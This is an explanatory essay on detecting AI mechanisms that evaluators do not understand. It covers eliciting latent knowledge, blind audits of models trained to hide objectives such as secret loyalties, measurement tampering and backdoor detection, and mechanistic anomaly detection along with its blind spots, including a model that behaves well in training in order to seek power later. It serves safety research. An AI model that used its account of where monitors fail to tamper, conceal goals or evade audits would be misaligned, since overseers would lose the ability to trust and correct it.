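People usually have an ordinary explanation for what they see. If a camera shows people living happily, the ordinary explanation is that they are safe and well and the camera is recording them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors or automata, or tiny computers might be controlling their neurons. Nobody can list every alternative, so Christiano and colleagues propose asking the system whether the ordinary explanation is true. If the honest answer is no, people can reject the plan that led to the picture, even if the system can only say that the real cause is beyond their understanding.

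In one example from Christiano and colleagues, Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Unknown to her, tiny machines in his brain altered the electric field in a neuron and made him say it. If Alice asks an AI system why Bob said 7, the researchers would accept the answer "randomness", because Alice has no more detailed explanation for such a choice and already treats the chemistry of neurons as random.

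Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time she can explain his answer: he learned it and is reporting it honestly. She doesn't know how memory works, but her explanation still refers to something real in Bob's brain. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a tiny machine that works out the answer, her explanation is false. Alice may understand the machines equally badly in both cases, but they make one of her beliefs false only in the second.

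The question can work even if the person's theory is wrong. Suppose people think miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, while the AI system knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the system should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. If a poisoner used the guest list to choose victims, it should say that miasma was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues treat this case as fuzzier than the others because the theory of miasma is too poor for many questions to have clear answers.

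Sometimes the evaluator has to ask about an object's history. Suppose people ask an AI system to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. It may be unclear whether the result is really a strawberry, since nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. But people can ask why it looks like a strawberry, and they may want the answer to be that it grew on a strawberry plant. The system could have built the plant too, so they ask where the plant came from, and trace its origins back to a plant that existed before the system did anything unusual.

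This approach would have helped in some real cases. Von Osten could have asked an honest reporter whether Hans tapped seven times because he had added 3 and 4, without suspecting that his own head was moving. A developer who asked where her lists of numbers came from could have learned that a model instructed to love wolves had written them. She might then have discarded the lists, even without knowing how digits could carry a preference.

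However, the evaluator needs a story specific enough to be false. "Evolution found a circuit that does the job" was true of Thompson's tone discriminator whatever its cells were doing. An evaluator who had written down the false claim that "the cells affect each other only through the wires" could have asked whether it was true. Similarly, "the model learned this from its training data" fits almost any mechanism in a language model. Unless developers commit to a more detailed story, most of what a trained model does will be like Bob's 7.

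A question can also be too strict. If an engineer asks whether anything leaves her sandbox except the final report, the answer is always yes, because heat does. A more useful question is whether anyone outside has learned something from the program other than through the report. That question is about what people know, so it covers channels she has never heard of. A truthful answer still requires a system that represents the leak and a reporter that doesn't just repeat what the engineer would believe.

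### Noise and plans

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that narrow elicitation doesn't distinguish real noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand, because people treat events they can't explain as random. Suppose Alice uses Bob's number to decide which of ten companies gets a contract. Whoever controls the machines in Bob's brain then controls the contract, but "randomness" is still an acceptable answer. Engineers who treat occasional memory errors as noise could be misled in the same way if a program controlled when the errors happened.

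The gap matters most for slow changes to people themselves. Someone might watch a ten-second advert, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible, and decide five years later to devote his life to making paperclips. Nothing he could see during those years would look wrong to him. An AI system that evaluated the advert by his later opinion would rate it as good for him.

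Christiano and colleagues suggest a defence that doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation. Before he watches anything, the man doesn't care which of many adverts he sees. After nearly all of them, his later self would think a world full of paperclips was a bad idea. So the system should consider all the futures that look equally good to him now, and average the opinions he would hold in them. If there are *n* such futures, and *r*ᵢ is the rating that his later self in future *i* would give to an outcome, then roughly:

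value of the outcome = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose there are 1,000 adverts, and he would rate the paperclip world at 100 after seeing one of them and at 0 after seeing any of the others. If the marketer shows him that one, his actual later self rates the world at 100, but the average across all the adverts is 0.1.

The defence relies on manipulation being rare unless someone arranges it. If every advert came from the same marketer, the average would be as distorted as any single opinion. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to include futures in which the adversary acted differently. The AI system would then have to estimate what would have happened if the adversary had chosen differently, perhaps without knowing which choices the adversary considered. They call their hope that it could do this "plausible but far from certain".

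The average can also be wrong when the unusual future is the healthy one. In another of their examples, people stay sane only in the air they are used to, and most other mixtures of gases drive them mad too gradually for anyone to notice. Averaging over possible atmospheres would then favour the opinions of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would let the system override the average and favour the conditions closest to those people are adapted to. But a future can resemble the past in some ways and differ in others, so the system has to judge which conditions matter, and an unmodelled condition would again be easy to overlook.

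### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

Philosophers of science study a similar problem. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they can think of, but this is reliable only if the true theory is among those they considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that it often wasn't, since scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported well and that later scientists accepted.

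One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's account of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. He infers that today's scientists are probably also missing serious alternatives to their most fundamental theories.

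So an evaluator who rules out all but one of the mechanisms she can think of hasn't established that the remaining one is correct. She could reserve some probability, say 10%, for "a mechanism I haven't thought of". But to update that figure after a test, she would need to know how likely the result was under such a mechanism, and she can't work that out for a mechanism she can't describe. Asking a system whether the familiar explanation is true avoids this calculation, but it only works if the system already has the answer.

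The philosopher Michael Devitt replied in 2011 that scientists have become better at thinking of alternatives as their methods have improved, so their earlier failures are a poor guide to the present. Stanford has responded that peer review and large-scale funding make modern science more cautious about radical ideas. Devitt's reply has some force for AI evaluation, because researchers can change any activation in a model and watch the result, which Pfungst could not do with a horse's brain. But a new AI model may use a mechanism that no earlier model had, so experience with old models may help less than experience in chemistry, where researchers study the same elements for centuries.

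Stanford's argument also doesn't help anyone find the missing alternatives. With a capable AI system, evaluators can at least look in the system itself, which may have learned a concept that people lack.

### Learning concepts from a chess program

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such concepts and teach them to people. AlphaZero learned chess without human knowledge and plays better than any person. It chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations and estimating how good each one is.

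The researchers did not decide in advance what to look for. They compared a continuation that AlphaZero preferred with one it had rated lower, and searched for a vector *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are AlphaZero's activations at the same step of the better and worse continuations. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Many vectors satisfy this, so the researchers chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. This vector picks out something that the better continuation has more of, without anyone having to say what it is.

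Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar. The researchers first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which didn't know a concept, could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared how accurately each remaining vector could be rebuilt from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. If the human patterns were at least as accurate, they dropped the concept as probably not new, which removed 27.1% of those left.

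Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
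| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because gains and losses spread this way should give at least 0.3 if the concepts are independent. Even with the larger error, the improvement would be unlikely to be due to chance.

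It's less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared concept puzzles with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The new puzzles may also have been easier or harder than the old ones.

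One puzzle shows why the concepts are hard to name. A grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination is new. The researchers describe the concept but warn that their description may not capture its full depth. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

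People can apparently learn part of a machine's concept from examples, without a name or definition. That could help an evaluator recognise new cases of an unfamiliar mechanism. But the method kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so it would discard the most alien ones. It also looks for concepts only in the system's activations. The evolved radio had none, so the method would have failed there, as a reporter would.

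### New words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for machine concepts. Calling something in a model "sentiment", for example, encourages people to assume that it matches the human idea. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words might capture any concept, which makes their claim weaker than their title. A short name is still useful, though, because people can combine it with other words.

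Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's list until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. In one experiment, the model Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2, and Gemma often refused to answer. The researchers could now refer to what Gemma rates highly, but they point out that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

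Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model what its new words meant in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. To check an answer, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. This test doesn't depend on whether people find the description convincing. In the table, 0% means the model's normal behaviour and 100% means behaviour as strong as in the training examples.

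| Meaning of the new word | New word | Model's description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The third row shows that a model can follow a word almost perfectly but describe it poorly. A description can also work for the model but mean something else to people. For the word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma offered the synonym "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. An evaluator who read "lack" in a report would probably not guess that it meant "brief". A system could therefore describe its mechanism accurately by its own usage and still mislead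 her.

To train a new word, researchers need two sets of examples that differ in the relevant way. They don't need to understand the difference, but they need something, such as Gemma's scores, to separate the sets. If a model started giving different answers after a move to another data centre, developers could train a word on the contrast and ask the model about it. They couldn't do this for a channel whose effects never varied.

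### Searching for a hidden objective

In a blind audit, researchers hide something in a model and others try to find it. This is the most direct test of whether people can find something without knowing what to ask. Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The flaws were invented. One was a supposed liking for chocolate in recipes, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

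Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. Because the experiment involved only one model and four teams, it is weak evidence about how much each kind of access helps, but it shows that an open-ended search can succeed.

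Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that the models don't reveal when asked directly. An AI agent searched for the behaviours, and its most effective tools used other models to generate many varied prompts. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against revealing it made audits harder still. A success rate from one set of planted behaviours may therefore be a poor guide to how well audits would detect a behaviour that arises by accident.

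Some newer methods need less guidance. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes retraining a small part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it, and the examples don't have to resemble the behaviour closely. The method is promising for unmodelled conditions, but the researchers have tested it only in controlled settings and haven't yet compared it with other auditing methods.

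Other methods need more prior knowledge than they first appear to. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting three objectives in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers searched for internal features that were more active when the model pursued an objective than in control conversations. The texts that most strongly activated the top features explicitly named the objective. But this comparison required someone to know which conversations showed the objective.

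A more basic limit of all these audits is that researchers can plant only what they can describe, and they need a known answer to score the auditors. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditors know they are looking for a preference but not its topic, and they succeed only if they name the preference, for example "preference for owls". A report that the model "seems biased" counts as a failure. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) instructs auditors to give the single most likely hidden behaviour in one or two sentences, even if the evidence is weak.

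These rules make sense when the answer is owls, because they stop auditors from getting credit for vague guesses. But an auditor who has no concept of a channel can't name it. She might at best report that the system's answers change after a restart and that she doesn't know why. That would be a valuable finding, but it would fail under both sets of rules.

A fairer test would give the auditor a system that relies on something the designers understand and the auditor doesn't. The auditor could be a language model trained only on texts written before some physical effect was discovered. The designers could give it credit for identifying the conditions under which the system fails, even if it can't explain why.

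## Can an unusual mechanism be flagged without being understood?

An auditor who can't name a system's mechanism might still notice that the system has started to use a different one. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging outputs that arise for a different reason than usual, without needing to understand that reason. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

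### The normal reason

Christiano returns to the vault whose cameras show a diamond. Developers first collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and they are sure nobody has tampered with anything. The predictor's forecasts for these cases follow a specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from different angles are consistent, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. A computer then searches for an explanation of why the predictor's calculations produce this pattern. The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor also forecasts a diamond on camera for a new plan, the computer checks whether the same explanation covers that forecast.

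If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but a stable arrangement of atoms no longer explains why. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the check. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, but here someone planned a huge disturbance that would leave the arrangement unchanged.

If the method worked, the transistor attack on the vault would also fail the check. Evaluators would only have to know that the false picture didn't arise in the usual way, not how the transistors produced it. They also wouldn't have to describe the usual process in words and rely on a reporter to say honestly whether that description holds.

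Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs. Christiano wants to flag inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even though the inputs themselves may look normal.

### What counts as a reason

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a much simpler world than a vault. The game of life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps on an otherwise empty grid.

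Some imaginary scientists can observe only two cells, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each is alive in 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, A would be alive and B alive exactly 100 steps later in 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this in 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They train a model that reproduces the readings. They don't know that it fills a grid at random with 10% live cells, applies the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what happens at A and B.

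In this example, a reason is an argument that starts from how the model works and estimates how often the pattern should occur. An argument that treats every cell as independent gets the rate badly wrong. A better argument is that (X) the five cells of a glider sometimes appear at the start, (Y) often nothing gets in their way, and the rules then carry the glider through A and, 100 steps later, through B. This gives a rate of about 0.004%, less than half the true rate but far closer than the first estimate.

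A computer checks a new case by testing whether X and Y happened in it. If two separate gliders hit A and B at the right moments, the readings are the same but the argument doesn't apply.

Most patterns have several causes, so the method needs a threshold. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the link between A and B, and some other pattern of cells explains 0.01%. The scientists might require an explanation to cover at least 99.9% of the link. The computer can then drop the rare cause, but not the gliders, and still have a good enough explanation, so it flags any new case that depends on the rare cause.

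The computer would probably also flag a real glider that came from a "glider gun", a structure that produces gliders repeatedly. Its history is unusual because the gliders in the trusted cases formed by chance at the start. ARC hopes to avoid such false alarms by looking for the latest cause that two sensors share. In the vault, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond might both give good readings because no robber came, or because the AI system stopped one. In both cases, the latest shared cause is the diamond's presence. If a robber tampers with the camera and the plate separately, the diamond's presence no longer links their readings. ARC was not sure that this approach would work.

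Nobody knows how to find such arguments for a large AI model. ARC's plan has three parts: define what an explanation is, find explanations, and check whether they cover a given case. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* names finding explanations as the main technical risk.

### Two ways to pass a primality test

The method also requires a computer to tell two mechanisms apart with a reasonable amount of computation. Christiano asked whether this is always possible when the mechanisms really differ, and his hardest example comes from prime numbers.

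Fermat's test checks whether a number *n* is prime by raising another number *a*, called the base, to the power *n* − 1 and dividing the result by *n*. If *n* is prime and doesn't divide *a*, the remainder is always 1. For example, 2¹² is 4,096, which is 13 × 315 + 1, so 13 passes. But 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 can't be prime.

The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes for every base that shares no factor with it. Since 3, 11 and 17 are themselves prime, Fermat's rule gives, for any such base:

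*a*² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3

*a*¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11

*a*¹⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 17

The test for 561 uses the power 560, which is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, which makes *a*⁵⁶⁰ − 1 divisible by all three, and therefore by 561. Unlike a prime, which passes because it has no smaller factors, 561 passes because of a coincidence among its factors. Mathematicians call such numbers Carmichael numbers.

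Of the bases from 1 to 560, 240 share a factor with 561, and any of these would show that 561 is composite. But if all the prime factors of a Carmichael number are large, only a very small fraction of bases will show this.

Suppose someone who knows only Fermat's test asks a computer for a number that passes it and has a property that is rare among primes but common among Carmichael numbers. The computer will probably return a Carmichael number, and the test result will be the same as for a prime. Similarly, an AI system that searches for plans with good-looking forecasts could end up tampering with a camera, even if nothing in its predictor distinguishes tampering from safety.

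The two reasons can be told apart in this example, because with 561 and base 2 the difference appears partway through the calculation. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67², or 4,489, by 561 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only remainders of 1 and 560 could give 1 when squared, so the 67 shows that 561 is not prime. Tests that check intermediate remainders like this are fast and reliable.

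People knew Fermat's test for centuries before they found, in the 1970s, fast tests without its weakness. Christiano saw no automatic way to turn the weaker test into a stronger one. A training process might likewise find a predictor that works like Fermat's test while developers have no way to find the stronger test.

He knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that every efficient method fails to tell apart. But he put the chance at only about 20% that a precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The claim would have to hold for every possible calculation, and failing to think of a counterexample is weak evidence for something so general. If the claim is false, developers will need to use some property of tampering besides its being a different mechanism.

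### Tests on small models

Experimenters can't yet extract the explanations that ARC wants, so they look for rougher signs that a mechanism has changed.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* in 2023. In one, a short Python program represents a vault as a list, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few commands on it. Three measurements then record how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one case where the measurements are faked, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector has altered the vault so that the other two measurements give the expected results.

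The training data had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements were positive even though the diamond was gone, and the detection methods were given no labels identifying these cases. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did worse than a model trained on the true answers. The researchers wrote the tampering themselves, so the results don't show how well the methods would catch tampering devised by an AI system.

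In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to give their best answer when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names as examples of normal behavior, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names.

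One of the simpler detectors records the average of the model's activations over the trusted cases and how much they usually vary, then flags cases unusually far from the average. Others estimate how much the answer would change if part of the model were altered. The table gives average scores for all the detectors on some of the tasks. As with the medical images, the score is AUC, so guessing gives 0.5.

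| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging whether a text is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but not reliably on anything else. On the last two tasks, Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, but the detectors mostly missed this difference. Running several detectors together would help less than it might seem, because most of the activation-based ones gave nearly the same rankings.

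When Bob's faulty rule gives the right answer, the output can't show which method the model used. The simple detector scored 0.83 on these cases with Mistral, compared with 0.79 when the two answers differed. This is encouraging because Christiano designed the method for this situation. But the detector may have recognised the type of name instead of the type of reasoning. Johnston and colleagues had already replaced an older version of the data, which had only one name of each type, because detectors seemed to be using the name. The models still learned which of the new names went with which behaviour.

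A newer method does not examine activations at all. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many slightly altered copies of a model by nudging its weights at random. For each copy they measure the loss, or error, on a set of trusted examples. They also measure the loss on the new input, treating the original model's answer as correct because no true label is available. If the model handles the new input in the same way as the trusted examples, the same nudges should damage both. So they calculate

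score = average over trusted examples of the correlation between (loss on the trusted example) and (loss on the new input)

and flag the input if the score is low.

The main test was on backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model. A well-hidden backdoor has to depend on weights that can change without affecting normal performance, or the model's owner would notice, so the two losses should diverge. On a standard set of image backdoors, the method averaged 0.93 on a rating where 1 is best, against 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUC was consistently at least 0.98, even when the models had been trained to disguise their activations.

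These results are much better than those of Johnston and colleagues, but backdoors may be easier to detect than naturally learned shortcuts. Keenan and colleagues also have early evidence that the method detects images of a kind the model wasn't trained on. Such images can be harmless, so a detector that flags them all may raise many false alarms.

False alarms matter most when unusual mechanisms rarely operate. Suppose an unusual mechanism produces one output in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of these outputs while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In 100,000 outputs, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

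### Backdoors and obfuscation

Christiano suggested backdoors as a test because the two mechanisms are clearly different and the experimenter knows the answer. In his strictest version, the defender must choose a detection method before the attacker designs a backdoor to beat it. He expected recognising an input that triggers a backdoor to be far easier than inspecting a model to determine whether it has one. ARC's 2024 paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies a formal definition of a backdoor.

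Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can tell how. According to a 2026 account of ARC's research, most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone obfuscated a model's weights this way, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch models during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms, which wouldn't help an evaluator who receives only the finished model.

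### Matolcsi's criticisms

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) sets out the objections of David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical. His main worry is that nobody has an algorithm for the method, or much idea of what one would look like, which makes his other objections hard to settle.

Matolcsi thinks the method would confuse harmless novelty with tampering. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI system's own swarm shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. Nobody has tampered with the cameras, but nothing like this happened in the trusted cases. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this event and exclude tampering. He suspects the method would falsely flag even a new type of drill, although his former colleagues expected such errors only with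 stranger events. Christiano himself had raised a similar problem. If nobody attempted a robbery in the trusted cases, a clever defence against one could look as suspicious as a fake video.

ARC proposes that incomplete tampering can make the cameras contradict each other. If someone deletes half the steps from an honest plan to defend the diamond, a robber may get it, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If someone deletes half the steps from a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. A computer could therefore run partial plans through the predictor and look for contradictions.

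Matolcsi likes this idea but gives cases where it fails. If the robber is doing the tampering, an AI system that defends only half the cameras would leave the same contradiction, even though its full plan was honest. An AI system could also hire people to tamper with the cameras. Carrying out half of that plan would probably lead to complete tampering or none, so no contradiction would appear. ARC hopes to handle this by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, but Matolcsi never understood how that would work.

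Matolcsi's last objection concerns a model that behaves well in training only because it wants power later. Christiano hoped that its eventual betrayal would count as an anomaly, because the change in its answers would come from a change in strategy rather than from the changing beliefs about the world that explain its answers in training. Matolcsi replies that such a model always does whatever helps it gain power, so in a sense it betrays people for its usual reason. It may also have misbehaved in small ways during training, so the trusted cases may already include some of what the detector is meant to catch.

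ARC researchers replied under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first post in the same series. One of them counts false alarms among the biggest objections. In 2026 another, who had recently returned to ARC, wrote that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of the questions in that post. These answers are mainly about which facts need an explanation. ARC used to accept that some facts about a model would have no explanation, such as a chess program's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. The worry was that "the model tells the truth" might also be accepted without explanation, which would hide any deception. ARC now aims to explain everything a model computes and to take as given only facts about the data the model receives. This goal is clearer, but it doesn't address the robot swarm.

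ARC also changed its priorities in 2025. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a shift towards understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's own view, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". He adds that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

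In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director estimates a 10% chance that the center will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes that explanations would let developers train models according to the causes of their behaviour, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations is probably the harder problem.

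### What this means for unmodelled channels

What follows is an inference from how the method works, since none of these experiments involved a channel unknown to the experimenters.

The method misses any channel that the system was already using in the trusted cases. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on some unidentified property of its chip every time it told two tones apart. If he had used his test tones as the trusted cases, that property would have been part of the normal reason, and a detector would have flagged nothing. Similarly, a detector trained on the horse Hans with questioners who knew the answers would have classified watching the questioner as normal, and would have flagged Hans if he had done the sum himself.

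Suppose an explanation has to cover at least 99% of 10,000 trusted cases, so it can miss up to 100. It can leave out a channel that produced the result in 50 of them, and the computer will flag that channel when it next appears. But if the channel produced the result in 200 cases, the explanation has to include it, and it passes as normal. Developers could avoid this by choosing trusted cases in which the channel was closed, but they could only do so deliberately if they knew about the channel.

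Hardware beneath the recorded activations is a second blind spot. A detector that reads only activations can't register a timing leak that leaves them unchanged, and a model that reads only its own activations can't report one for the same reason. A hardware effect that changes the model's answers is easier to catch because it also changes the activations. The method of Keenan and colleagues might still miss such an effect if it is brief, because the method runs altered copies of the model many times and the effect may be over by then.

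So the method is most useful when a system starts using a channel that it didn't use in the trusted cases, and the change shows in its activations. Take the skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks, and suppose that none of the trusted photographs had contained ink. If it was later given a photograph with an ink ring, it might label the lesion cancerous because of the ring, and its activations would probably differ from those in the trusted cancer cases. A detector could flag the photograph even if nobody had thought about ink. A doctor who compared the flagged photographs with the others would then have a good chance of noticing the rings.
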